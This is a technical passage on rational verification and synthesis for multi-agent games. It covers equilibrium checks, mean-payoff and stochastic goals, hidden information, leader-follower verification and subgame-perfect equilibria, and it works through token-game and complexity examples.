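In the token game, agent 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from the start, so its threshold must be 1. Agent 2 then gets a payoff of 0 and would deviate if the token ever reached b. The only equilibrium outcome is "a for ever", so E-Nash fails for φ = **GF** a ∧ **GF** b. With yes-or-no goals, agent 1 was indifferent between keeping the token and sharing it, but now always passing it would halve agent 1's payoff.

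Swapping the weights helps, as swapping the goals did. Let agent 1 receive 1 at b and agent 2 receive 1 at a. Each agent can secure ½ by always passing the token, and the other can hold it to ½ by passing the token straight back. All punishment values are therefore ½, so no state or action is deleted. In every equilibrium both agents get at least ½, which is possible only if the token visits both states infinitely often. The alternating play is an equilibrium outcome, so both E-Nash and A-Nash hold for φ.

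For an LTL specification, the search in step 4 uses an extension of LTL that can also state that an agent's average is at least zᵢ. Model checking for this extension is still in PSPACE. For a GR(1) specification, a linear program does the same job. It has one variable xₑ for every remaining edge e, which represents how often the repeating part of the path uses e. The conditions are:

- no xₑ is negative, and their sum is at least 1;
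- at every state, the edges leading in are used as often as the edges leading out;
- for every agent i, the sum of (wᵢ(s) − zᵢ) · xₑ over all edges e is at least 0, where s is the state that e leaves and wᵢ(s) is agent i's weight there;
- for every θ, the edges leaving states that satisfy θ have a total use of at least 1.

The last condition makes every θ recur. The specification also holds if some ψ stops recurring, so for each ψ we solve another program in which the edges leaving the states where ψ holds have a total use of 0.

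With the exchanged weights, the token game has four edges, one for keeping and one for passing at each of a and b. The second condition requires both passes to be used equally often. The third requires the token to leave a as often as it leaves b, counting a "keep" as leaving and returning. Using each pass once and never keeping the token is a solution, which corresponds to the alternating play.

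These conditions do not guarantee that the chosen edges form one path. If the first step of a game leads to either of two separate loops, the program can split its weight equally between them and return averages that no play achieves. We should therefore run it separately on each reachable part of the graph in which every state can reach every other. Even then, meeting a threshold exactly may require a play that no finite-state machine can produce, one that moves between two loops and stays longer each time so that the effect of the moves on the average shrinks to zero.

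Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, finds the same limitation in a related problem, where a group of agents must use one strategy to guarantee both a temporal goal and an average. Finite memory can achieve every threshold strictly below the best value possible with unlimited memory. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even for a single average, because the temporal goal has to hold whatever the other agents do. In E-Nash, φ has to hold on only one play, and the punishments involve only averages.

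The NP-completeness in the table comes from guessing the thresholds of many agents, and it holds even when φ is trivially true.

We can use the same method to look for an equilibrium with a high total payoff. We add an agent that can't influence the play and whose weight at each state is the sum of the others' weights. Then we require this agent's average weight to reach the desired total.

### Why more agents raise the cost

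The transition table alone grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions at every state. The polynomial-time result for simultaneous Büchi games is relative to the size of an input that includes this table, so checking a system with many components may still be slow.

Combining many goals on one play is a separate source of difficulty, which the hardness proof by Rajasekaran and Vardi isolates. The proof reduces from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether k finite automata all accept some common word. Each of k agents gets one automaton, and agent 0 chooses every letter, including an extra letter that ends the word. The other agents have only one action each. An equilibrium in which everyone wins exists exactly when the automata accept a common word. Since no agent loses in such an equilibrium, there are no deviations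 to check.

For example, suppose ten agents each want agent 0 to press a stop button at a step divisible by a different prime from 2 to 29. An automaton for the prime p needs p states to count the steps, plus one for success and one for failure, so the ten automata have 149 states in total. The first step that satisfies all ten agents is number 6,469,693,230.

The algorithm still needs only polynomial memory, because it guesses such a play step by step, as it does for automaton-defined preferences. It computes each loser's punishment region by solving a separate safety game, which takes polynomial time.

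### Goals that must hold with probability one

In a *stochastic game*, a joint action gives a probability for each possible next state. Fixing every agent's strategy therefore gives a probability distribution over plays rather than a single play, so we have to define what it means for an agent to achieve its goal.

In *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021) count a goal as reached if it holds with probability one. Their method also covers agents that only want their goal to hold with probability above zero. Strategies may use randomness and unlimited memory. A choice of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent whose goal has a probability below one could raise it to one by changing only its own strategy.

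In their example, a sender and a receiver aim to transmit n blocks of data over a noisy channel. At each step, either can communicate or stay idle. If both communicate, the next block gets through with probability 1 − p. If the block is lost or either agent is idle, they start again from the first block. With n = 10 and p = 0.1, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If both always communicate, they eventually succeed with probability one. An ordinary model checker would reject the system because of the run on which every attempt fails, although that run has probability zero.

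Both agents staying idle forever is also an equilibrium, because neither can transmit alone. A-Nash therefore fails for "the data eventually arrives", although E-Nash holds.

E-Nash and A-Nash remain 2EXPTIME-complete, as they were without chance. The algorithm again deletes everything that lets a loser escape punishment. A joint action is now safe only if, whatever action the loser chooses, every next state with positive probability lies in the loser's punishment region. Gutierrez and colleagues then treat the remaining game as a problem for one decision-maker facing chance and look for a strategy that satisfies φ and all the winners' goals with probability one.

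Chance makes membership harder. Without it, we could test a given protocol with an ordinary model checker, but chance means that testing even one agent's deviations requires solving a stochastic problem with an LTL goal, which is 2EXPTIME-complete.

The relation between E-Nash and A-Nash also changes. In the heads-or-tails game, suppose both agents pick at random with equal probability. Neither reaches its goal with probability one, and neither could do so by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. No equilibrium makes "the picks match" or "the picks differ" certain, because the losing agent could then win for certain by switching its pick. The answer to E-Nash is therefore no for both a formula and its negation, although an equilibrium exists. Without chance or randomness, two such answers would mean the game has no equilibrium. To decide A-Nash for φ here, we have to look for an equilibrium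 in which ¬φ has a probability above zero.

### Agents that maximise a probability

An agent may also prefer a 51% chance of success to a 50% chance. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximise the probability of their LTL goals without randomising their choices. They prove that with three agents, even in turn-based games, it is undecidable whether some equilibrium satisfies φ with probability one.

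The proof uses machines with two counters, whose programs can increase a counter, decrease it, or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every such program, whether it halts. Hyland and colleagues turn a program into a game in which agent 0 simulates it and wants it never to halt. Agent 0 represents a counter's value by going round a loop that many times, and each round changes the chances of winning for the other two agents, A and B. At any stage, A and B can leave the simulation and accept a fixed chance of winning instead.

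When agent 0 wins with probability one, its protocol is an equilibrium only if A's chance of winning is exactly ½ at every stage. The probabilities are chosen so that this chance is ½ exactly when agent 0 has updated both counters correctly. An equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability one therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever. This encoding doesn't work when agents care only whether a probability equals one, because they are then indifferent between probabilities below one.

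Restricting the strategies can make the problem decidable:

| Strategies allowed | E-Nash | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| any without randomness | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete for finite-state machines |
| any that observe states but not actions | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete for finite-state machines |
| machines with a fixed bound on their size | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

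Hiding the actions doesn't make the problem decidable, because the simulation never uses them. The problem becomes decidable if memory has a bound fixed in advance, because only finitely many protocols are left to test. Without such a bound, requiring strategies to be finite-state machines is not enough, and Hyland and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the problem is then undecidable with 14 agents.

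The bound can also exclude equilibria. In a two-agent example from the same paper, agent 2 has no chance of winning in either of the two memoryless equilibria. A check limited to memoryless strategies would miss another equilibrium, in which the agents remember whether the first round is over and each wins with probability ⅓.

Undecidability can arise even without chance in the game itself. Bouyer and colleagues cite a similar result for games that have no random events but allow agents to randomise, and they therefore consider only pure strategies.

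### Hidden information

So far, all agents have observed the same things. Real components often observe different parts of a system, as when a server has access to its own queue but not to another server's. If agents with different observations can remember everything they have observed, E-Nash is undecidable for LTL goals, even without chance.

The reason goes back to a result on distributed systems that Pnueli and Rosner published in 1990. Take a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that writes symbols on a tape. A *configuration* is a complete description of the machine at one moment. Agents 1 and 2 each wait for a start signal from agent 3, and then have to write out configurations symbol by symbol. Each sees only its own signal and not what the other writes. Their shared goal ψ requires that:

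- both begin with the machine's initial configuration;
- if they start at the same time, they write the same symbols;
- if one starts exactly one configuration later than the other, the earlier agent is always one computation step ahead;
- neither ever writes a configuration in which the machine has halted.

An LTL formula can express these conditions because one computation step changes only a few neighbouring symbols and the two texts appear side by side.

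Suppose agent 1 starts one configuration earlier. While agent 2 writes the initial configuration, agent 1 must write the one that follows it. Agent 1 doesn't know when agent 2 started, so it has to write this second configuration in every case. If both start together, agent 2 must write the same second configuration. The same argument fixes every later configuration in turn. The agents can therefore guarantee ψ only if the machine never halts, and only by writing out its true computation.

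To turn this into E-Nash, we give agent 3 the goal ¬ψ and use ψ as the specification. As in the reduction from synthesis, an equilibrium that satisfies ψ exists exactly when agents 1 and 2 can guarantee ψ against every pattern of signals. An algorithm for E-Nash would therefore decide whether a Turing machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

**Two agents.** The construction needs two agents that coordinate against a third without sharing what they know, which can't happen in a two-agent game. If agent 2 deviates, only agent 1's strategy matters from then on, and vice versa. We can therefore check the two punishments separately, each as a game with one partly informed player, and look for a play that passes both checks. Hyland and colleagues report that two-agent games with LTL goals are decidable.

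**Ordered observations.** The problem is also decidable if we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next. In the strategy tree, an agent must take the same action at all histories it can't tell apart. We start with the best-informed agent, nondeterminise the automaton and project that agent's strategy away. Then we merge all histories that the next agent can't tell apart. The automaton sends its copies for the merged histories to one node, where they all read the same label. The automaton is then alternating again, so we nondeterminise it before the next projection.

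Each level of information can thus add an exponential blowup. The method fails if two agents each see something the other doesn't, because merging histories for one of them removes distinctions that the other's strategy depends on. Kupferman and Vardi used this method for distributed systems in 2001, and Raphaël Berthon and colleagues extended it to a version of Strategy Logic with hidden information in 2017.

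This ranking does not need to include deviations. If there is no chance and the other agents' strategies are fixed, a deviation produces a single play. The deviating agent can plan its actions in advance and follow the plan by counting steps, so it can achieve as much as an agent that sees everything. The automaton can therefore still test all of the deviating agent's actions at every history.

**Bounded memory.** Limiting memory restores decidability here too, for any number of agents and any observations. For games described by reactive modules, Hyland and colleagues cite bounds of NEXPTIME (exponential time with guessing) for memoryless strategies and PSPACE for machines of bounded size. Memoryless strategies probably have the higher bound because a short module description can generate exponentially many states, and a memoryless strategy may prescribe a different action at each of them,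 whereas a machine of bounded size has a short description. With either restriction, a negative answer to E-Nash rules out only equilibria within the limit, and agents with more memory may still have one that satisfies φ.

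## Checking one fixed strategy against agents who respond rationally

In E-Nash and A-Nash, every agent can deviate. But a designer often controls one agent. For example, a server's developer can fix its behaviour, publish it and let the clients adapt. The agent with the fixed strategy is the *leader*, and the others are the *followers*. A *rational response* gives each follower a strategy so that no follower gains by deviating alone while the leader's strategy stays the same.

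The leader sticks to its strategy even if it would gain by changing it. Suppose agent 1 is the leader in the token game and always passes the token, while agent 2 always keeps it. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better to keep the token from the start. But agent 2 reaches its goal, so its strategy is a rational response.

### Cooperative, non-cooperative and universal checks

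Given the leader's strategy, a designer can run two checks:

- The **cooperative** check succeeds if φ holds on the outcome of at least one rational response.
- The **non-cooperative** check succeeds if φ holds on the outcomes of all rational responses.

The cooperative check is enough if the designer can also recommend a response to the followers. Otherwise, the non-cooperative check is safer. In most papers, φ is the leader's goal. That goal has no other role here because the leader never deviates.

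Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, also let the leader be described by a nondeterministic finite-state machine, which leaves some choices open and may allow infinitely many strategies. A program normally runs deterministically, but a protocol may give its implementer some freedom. The **universal** non-cooperative check succeeds if φ holds for every allowed strategy and every rational response to it.

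### Multiplying the game by the leader's machine

We can reduce these checks to questions about ordinary equilibria. Suppose first that the leader's machine is deterministic. We build a *product game*, in which each state pairs a game state with a memory state of the machine. Wherever the leader has a choice, we keep only the action that the machine prescribes. The followers keep all their actions, and their goals still depend only on the game state.

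The leader has no choices left in the product, so the Nash equilibria of the product correspond exactly to the rational responses. The cooperative check is therefore E-Nash on the product, and the non-cooperative check is A-Nash.

If agent 1 always passes the token, its machine needs only one memory state. The product is the original graph without the edge from a to itself. If agent 1 instead keeps the token once after each arrival and then passes it, the machine needs two memory states, "keep next" and "pass next". Of the four pairs, the play can reach three: (a, keep next), (a, pass next) and (b, keep next).

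The following table gives the results for agent 1's two simplest strategies. The first two rows use agent 2's original goal, and the last two use a goal that requires visiting both states infinitely often.

| Agent 2's goal | Agent 1's strategy | Outcomes of rational responses | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GF** b | always pass | all plays of the product | succeeds | fails |
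| **GF** b | always keep | a for ever | fails | fails |
| **GF** a ∧ **GF** b | always pass | both states infinitely often | succeeds | succeeds |
| **GF** a ∧ **GF** b | always keep | a for ever | fails | fails |

In the first row, agent 2 reaches its goal whatever it does, because the token comes straight back whenever agent 2 passes it. Always passing the token and keeping it forever are therefore both rational responses, but only the first satisfies φ.

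No other strategy for agent 1 helps in this case. If agent 1 never passes the token, φ fails because the token stays at a. If agent 1 passes it at some point, agent 2 can keep it forever and satisfy **GF** b.

With the new goal, agent 2 can succeed against a leader that always passes, so every rational response must succeed, and φ holds. This depends on agent 1's commitment, because A-Nash would still fail in the original game, where "a for ever" remains an equilibrium outcome.

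For the universal check, Brice and colleagues add a player called Demon to the product. Demon makes the choices that the machine leaves open and always gets the same payoff, so it never gains by deviating. Any way of making these choices can therefore be part of an equilibrium, and the check amounts to A-Nash in this larger game.

Suppose agent 2 has the new goal and the protocol lets agent 1 keep the token at most once after each arrival. The universal check then succeeds, because agent 2 can still make the token visit both states infinitely often. The check fails if the protocol sets no limit on how long agent 1 can keep the token, because agent 1 could then keep it for ever. These machines have no acceptance condition, so they can't require agent 1 to pass the token on eventually without setting a limit.

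### What verification costs

The product is only polynomially larger than the game and the machine, so the checks are not much harder than the corresponding equilibrium questions. They are also at least as hard, because adding a leader with no choices turns any equilibrium question into a check. Both checks are therefore 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals.

Brice and colleagues study the non-cooperative check for five kinds of payoff in turn-based games. For parity goals, mean payoff and reaching a target as early as possible, the problem is coNP-complete for both deterministic and nondeterministic machines, so every "no" answer has a short proof.

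The check is undecidable for *energy* goals, where each step adds to or draws from an agent's store and the agent wins if its store never falls below zero. The proof simulates a two-counter machine, representing each counter with the stores of two agents. If the play treats a positive counter as zero, one of that counter's agents can leave the simulation and win. If the play lowers a counter that is already zero, the other agent's store falls below zero, and that agent would have done better to stay at the start. Therefore, only a correct simulation can be an equilibrium outcome.

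When agents have energy goals, an algorithm can still detect every failing strategy by searching through finite-state equilibria until it finds one that violates the specification, but it can't confirm every correct strategy.

For *discounted* payoffs, where the reward at step n is multiplied by λⁿ for some λ below 1, an algorithm can eventually confirm every correct strategy. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can also detect every failing strategy. Such an algorithm would settle the open problem of deciding, given numbers a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t.

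### When there is no rational response

Like A-Nash, the non-cooperative check succeeds trivially when there is no equilibrium, so a leader's strategy passes if it leaves the followers with no rational response. Brice and colleagues call this the "temptation of chaos".

They also suggest a stricter check, which tests the leader against responses that are as rational as possible. A response counts if no follower could gain more than ε by deviating, where ε is the smallest number for which such a response exists. If goals are yes-or-no, counted as 0 and 1, and there is no exact equilibrium, then ε is 1 and every response counts, so φ has to hold on every play of the product. In the turn-based games they study, the stricter check makes a difference only for mean payoff when the followers respond with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a more demanding notion of rationality.

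### Searching for the leader's strategy

*Rational synthesis* is the problem of finding a strategy for the leader instead of checking a given one. Fisman and colleagues introduced the cooperative form, in which the algorithm also returns a response to recommend to the followers. Let agent 0 be the leader, and let ψ_F be the equilibrium condition for the followers only. The two forms are

- cooperative: ∃x₀ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ β (ψ_F ∧ φ);
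- non-cooperative: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ β (ψ_F → φ).

The cooperative formula, like the one for E-Nash, has one quantifier alternation. In the non-cooperative formula, the leader adds a second alternation, with ∃ for the leader's strategy, ∀ for the followers' strategies and ∃ for a profitable deviation.

*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where the leader has to help a follower. The follower starts at state 1 and can stay there or move to state 2. At state 2, the leader can stay or move on to state 3. The leader wants the play to reach state 2, and the follower wants it to reach state 3. If the leader's strategy is to stay at state 2, the follower gains nothing by moving and may remain at state 1 forever. If the leader's strategy is to move on to state 3, every rational response passes through state 2, so the leader reaches its goal.

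Whether a play is rational depends on what the leader would have done on other branches of the tree. We therefore cannot treat non-cooperative synthesis as a game between the leader and all the followers together, in which the leader must satisfy φ on every play that results from a rational response to *some* leader strategy. In the example, staying at state 1 is a rational response to a leader that would stay at state 2, so this game would also count that play against a leader that moves on to state 3.

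### A tree automaton for non-cooperative synthesis

Condurache and colleagues solve the problem for turn-based games using a strategy tree labelled only with the leader's actions. Each branch that follows these actions is a possible play, and the followers' choices determine which one occurs.

A play contains a *good deviation* if some follower misses its goal on the play but could have left it at some point and then won whatever the other followers did. The plays without a good deviation are exactly the outcomes of rational responses, so the leader's strategy solves the problem if every branch that follows it satisfies φ or contains a good deviation.

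A nondeterministic tree automaton can check this by guessing the good deviations. It keeps two sets of followers on each branch:

- W contains the followers who the automaton has guessed can win from here.
- D contains the followers who the automaton has guessed could have left this branch earlier and won.

When the automaton guesses a good deviation for follower i, it picks the child to which i should move, and puts i in W there and in D at the other children. Whenever a follower in W has to move again, the automaton picks the child that continues the follower's winning strategy, and moves the follower from W to D at the other children. It accepts a branch if every follower in W reaches its goal and either φ holds or some follower in D misses its goal. Branches on which the leader departs from its own strategy don't count.

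Take the token game with agent 1 always passing and agent 2 wanting to visit both states infinitely often. The automaton guesses that agent 2 should always pass too:

| Branch | Agent 2 ends up in | Why the automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, a, b, … | W | agent 2 reaches its goal, and φ holds |
| agent 2 sometimes keeps the token, but always passes it eventually | D | φ holds |
| agent 2 eventually keeps the token for ever | D | agent 2 misses its goal |

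The automaton rejects the tree when agent 2 has its original goal **GF** b, because φ fails on the path a, b, b, b, …. Agent 2 already reaches its goal on this path, so it has no good deviation.

This method handles "for all strategies of the followers" through the branches of the tree and "there is a profitable deviation" through the automaton's guesses, so it needs no complementation step between the two quantifiers.

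### What synthesis costs

The last column of the table assumes a fixed number of agents. All entries are for turn-based games and come from Condurache and colleagues, who take some of them from earlier work.

| Goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
| reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
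| parity | NP-complete | between PSPACE and EXPTIME | in PSPACE, at least as hard as NP and coNP |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | between PSPACE and EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The number of states in the tree automaton is exponential in the number of followers, because each state stores two sets of followers. But each follower enters W at most once and never leaves D, so the sets change only a few times along any branch. For the goals in the first two rows, we can stop exploring a branch soon after the sets stop changing. The explored part of each branch then has polynomial length, so the algorithm can explore the branches one at a time in polynomial memory.

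The PSPACE-hardness proof shows why the non-cooperative version is difficult. It starts from a logical formula whose Boolean variables have alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. The leader sets the "there is" variables and one follower sets the others. Whenever a variable gets a value, a different follower, assigned to that value, may stop the play, and everyone then wins. If nobody stops it, the follower who set variables picks a clause, and the leader picks a variable or negated variable from that clause.

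The leader now loses, and so does the follower assigned to the value that would make the leader's pick true. If the pick is true, this follower could have stopped the play and won, so the play isn't a rational response. If the pick is false, the follower never had a turn and cannot gain by deviating. The leader can therefore succeed only by making every clause true, so that some follower has a reason to deviate from each play that the leader loses.

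For LTL goals, the general bound for two alternations is 3EXPTIME, but the table shows that non-cooperative synthesis is easier than that. The deterministic parity automaton for an LTL goal may have doubly exponentially many states but needs only exponentially many colours. The emptiness test for the tree automaton takes time polynomial in the number of states and roughly exponential in the number of colours, so the total time remains doubly exponential.

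The lower bound comes from ordinary synthesis. If the only follower has a goal that is always true, all its strategies are rational responses, so the leader must satisfy φ against every behaviour of the follower. Fisman and colleagues use the same follower in their hardness argument for the cooperative version, but that argument fails because the follower could help the leader. Giving the follower the goal ¬φ, as in the reduction from synthesis to E-Nash, repairs it.

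### Simultaneous moves

With simultaneous moves, whether a deviation pays depends on what the other followers do at the same step. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, therefore replace the tree automaton with a game between two players, Eve and Adam. They keep the sets W and D, and each step of the original game becomes four moves:

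1. Eve names an action for the leader and one for each follower in W.
2. Adam names an action for every follower.
3. Eve sees these actions and may propose deviations for followers who are in neither set.
4. Adam decides what the followers actually do, which determines the next state and the new sets.

They report that non-cooperative synthesis is in PSPACE for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals, and in EXPTIME for Muller goals. With a fixed number of agents, the first four cases are in PTIME.

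However, the construction is too strict. In the first move, Eve has to name a deviating follower's actions before the other followers act, while a deviator in a Nash equilibrium responds to strategies that are already fixed. Suppose follower 1 can accept a result that is bad for itself and the leader, or play a game with follower 2 in which each picks heads or tails. Follower 1 and the leader win if the picks match and lose otherwise. Follower 2 is happy with any result.

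Follower 2's strategy fixes its pick, so follower 1 can always match it. The leader therefore wins in every rational response. But in the auxiliary game, Adam can wait for follower 1's pick and have follower 2 choose the other side. Eve then loses, and the method wrongly reports that the leader has no suitable strategy. Letting Eve choose the deviator's actions after seeing the other followers' actions, as in the punishment games for LTL goals, would probably fix this. I expect the complexity bounds would still hold, but they would need a new proof.

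### Preferences that make synthesis undecidable

The results are different when an automaton compares pairs of plays to express each agent's preferences. Bruyère and colleagues obtain the following results for turn-based games:

| Leader's strategy | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| given by a deterministic machine | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| any strategy allowed by a nondeterministic machine | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
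| to be found | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The first row follows from the product method and the automaton for equilibrium outcomes. For cooperative synthesis, we use the same automaton without the check for the leader's deviations. In the token game with agent 1 as leader, this automaton accepts the plays that satisfy **G** a ∨ **GF** b. One of them is a, b, a, b, …, so cooperative synthesis succeeds for φ.

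The two undecidable cases are closely related. The universal cooperative check fails if some allowed strategy has no rational response that satisfies φ. Finding such a strategy is non-cooperative synthesis for ¬φ.

The proof for non-cooperative synthesis needs only one follower and uses the infinite Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. An instance is a finite set of tiles, each with a non-empty top word and a non-empty bottom word. The question is whether some infinite sequence of tiles spells the same word on the top and bottom lines.

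For example, let tile 1 have x on top and xy below, and let tile 2 have yx on top and x below. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, … spells xyxxyx… on both lines, so it is a solution. Repeating tile 1 forever is not a solution, because the lines differ at the second letter.

In the game that encodes an instance, the leader names tiles one at a time. After each tile, the follower can ask for another, exit to the top, or exit to the bottom. After an exit to the top, the play spells the top word of the last tile, and the leader then continues with any infinite word it chooses. An exit to the bottom works the same way with the bottom word.

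Write Tₖ for the play in which the follower exits to the top after k tiles, Bₖ for the corresponding exit to the bottom, and M for the play without an exit. The follower's preferences are:

- It always prefers T₁ to M.
- It prefers B₁ to T₁ if both plays spell the same word after the exit.
- It prefers Tₖ to Tₖ₊₁ if the leader's continuation in Tₖ is the whole word that Tₖ₊₁ spells after its exit.
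- It prefers Bₖ₊₁ to Bₖ if the leader's continuation in Bₖ is the whole word that Bₖ₊₁ spells after its exit.

The specification is false on every play, so the leader succeeds only if there is no rational response. The follower must be able to improve on every play, which requires the endless chain

… < T₃ < T₂ < T₁ < B₁ < B₂ < B₃ < …,

with M also below T₁.

If the instance has a solution, the leader names the solution's tiles in order. After an exit, the leader continues with the top or bottom words of the remaining tiles. All the conditions then hold, so the follower can always do better.

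Conversely, suppose the follower can always do better. Each condition must then hold, because it gives the follower its only possible improvement on the corresponding play. By the third condition, the leader's continuation in T₁ begins with the top word of the second tile, then that of the third, and so on. T₁ therefore spells the entire top line. Likewise, B₁ spells the entire bottom line, and the two lines are equal by the second condition.

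A finite automaton can check each of these preferences by reading two plays in parallel. The words it compares are offset by only a bounded number of letters, which it can store. The infinitely many comparisons together cover the whole sequence of tiles, though no single one does. With yes-or-no goals, such a chain is impossible because an agent that moves from failure to success cannot improve further.

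The problem remains undecidable even when the follower always has a rational response. To show this, Bruyère and colleagues let the follower leave at the start for a separate part of the game, where the leader chooses between a good and a bad result. Leaving is always a rational response. Using a variant of the tile problem in which one particular tile must recur infinitely often, they prove the stronger result that no algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time, and none can confirm every "no".

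A designer can still go through finite-state machines for the leader one by one and run the non-cooperative check on each. This search finds a suitable machine if there is one, but otherwise it may never end. Bruyère and colleagues suggest that synthesis may become decidable again for more restricted preferences. Their main candidate is preferences that depend only on which of finitely many classes each play belongs to, which would rule out the letter-by-letter comparisons used in the proof.

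## Choosing what counts as rational behaviour

The checks so far mostly assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium. But a designer may not regard all the plays this allows as rational. One agent may deter another from changing strategy with a threat that it would not want to carry out. Or a group may get a result that all its members could improve on by changing strategy together.

Two variants of the token game, in which only the goals change, show these faults separately:

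| | Goal of agent 1 | Goal of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat variant | **F** b ∧ **GF** a | **GF** a |
| Stalemate variant | **GF** a ∧ **GF** b | **GF** a ∧ **GF** b |

Suppose both agents always keep the token, so that it stays at a for ever.

In the threat variant, agent 2 reaches its goal and agent 1 doesn't, because the token never visits b. Agent 1 gains nothing by passing the token, since agent 2 would then keep it forever. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if agent 1 did pass the token, agent 2 would miss its own goal by keeping it, and could still reach that goal by passing the token back.

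In the stalemate variant, both agents fail. Neither can succeed alone, because whoever receives the token keeps it. If both switched to always passing, both would succeed.

Brice illustrates the first fault with a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars at once. A protocol decides who goes first, and if anyone jumps the queue, all the other cars stop permanently. This is a Nash equilibrium because no driver gains by jumping the queue, but the other drivers also want to get home, so they have a reason not to stop permanently.

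### Equilibrium after every history

A choice of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur when everyone follows the protocol. The *subgame* after a history h starts at the last state of h. Each agent uses the part of its strategy that applies after h, and a goal holds if h followed by the new play satisfies it. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965.

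In the threat variant, always keeping the token fails this test after the history a, b. Agent 2 misses its goal by keeping the token, but if it passed the token back, agent 1 would keep it at a for ever and **GF** a would hold.

The subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the plays that satisfy **F** b ∧ **GF** a. After any history, agent 2 can secure **GF** a by always passing, so **GF** a must hold in every subgame. If agent 1 passes at the start and then follows the protocol, the token visits b and then visits a infinitely often. Agent 1 can therefore secure its goal, so it must reach it in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Conversely, any play that satisfies **F** b ∧ **GF** a is a subgame-perfect outcome, because the agents can follow it and always pass after a deviation. If a designer wants agent 2 to get the token at least once, the answer is no under A-Nash but yes under the same check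 over subgame-perfect equilibria.

Subgame perfection doesn't rule out any play in the stalemate variant, so the equilibrium check gives the same answers as ordinary model checking. Always keeping the token is a Nash equilibrium after every history, because a single agent that passes the token never gets it back. The agents can therefore support any play as a subgame-perfect outcome by following it and keeping the token forever after a deviation.

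The original token game doesn't change either, because agent 2 wants to keep the token at b in that game. So "a for ever" remains an equilibrium outcome.

### Starting the deviation check at every node

Strategy Logic can express subgame perfection if the goals don't depend on any finite prefix of the play. As before, β binds each agent i to xᵢ. The formula for a subgame-perfect equilibrium that satisfies φ is

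∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ( β φ ∧ ∀z₁ … ∀zₙ (1, z₁) … (n, zₙ) **G** β ψ_NE ).

The strategies z₁ to zₙ can lead the play to any history. From there, β assigns the agents their prescribed strategies again, and ψ_NE must hold. The z strategies and the deviations inside ψ_NE are both universally quantified, so the formula has one quantifier alternation, like the one for E-Nash. The general bound for LTL goals is therefore still 2EXPTIME.

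The direct tree automaton needs only a small change. For Nash equilibrium, its initial state starts one check per agent at the root, either *wins i* or *fails i*. For subgame perfection, we replace that state with a state *everywhere*, which has colour 0 and the transition

(both children, *everywhere*) ∧ (wins 1 ∨ fails 1) ∧ (wins 2 ∨ fails 2).

Each node of the tree receives one copy of the state *everywhere*, which starts a new set of checks there. This state needs an even colour because it continues for ever on every branch. For the original token game, the automaton still has nine states.

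In the threat variant, **F** b depends on the beginning of the play, so a check that starts late needs a record of whether the token has already visited b. We can keep this record in the game by splitting a into a₀, before the first visit to b, and a₁, after it. Agent 1's goal becomes **GF** a₁, and agent 2's becomes **GF** (a₀ ∨ a₁).

On the tree in which both agents always keep the token, the Nash automaton chooses *fails 1* and *wins 2* at the root. The copies for *fails 1* pass through b and read that agent 2 keeps the token there, which is enough to show that agent 1 can't gain. No copy checks whether keeping it is in agent 2's interest. The new automaton also starts a check for agent 2 at b. This check fails with *wins 2* because the token stays at b, and with *fails 2* because one of its branches returns to a and stays there, so the new automaton rejects the tree.

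### Letting requirements settle

For parity goals, Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels used alternating tree automata to decide in exponential time whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in which given agents win and given others lose. They also proved the problem NP-hard. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021) later showed in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* that it is NP-complete, using a method that works with the states of the game instead of the tree of histories.

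A *requirement* λ assigns each state a value of 1 or 0. The value is 1 if the agent that owns the state accepts only plays that reach its goal, and 0 if the agent also accepts plays that don't. A play is *λ-consistent* if it meets the owner's requirement at every state it visits.

The *negotiation function* turns λ into a new requirement. The new value at a state is the best result that its owner can secure when the other agents may punish it only in ways that respect λ. We can compute this value with a game between Prover and Challenger, where Challenger acts for the owner:

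1. Prover proposes a λ-consistent play from the current state.
2. Challenger accepts it, or follows it up to a state that the owner controls and takes a different edge there.
3. After such a deviation, Prover has to propose a new λ-consistent play from the state that Challenger has moved to.

The new value is 1 if Challenger can make sure that the owner reaches its goal. In the threat variant, the values change as follows, where λ₀ requires nothing and each later requirement comes from the one before it:

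| State | Owner | λ₀ | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

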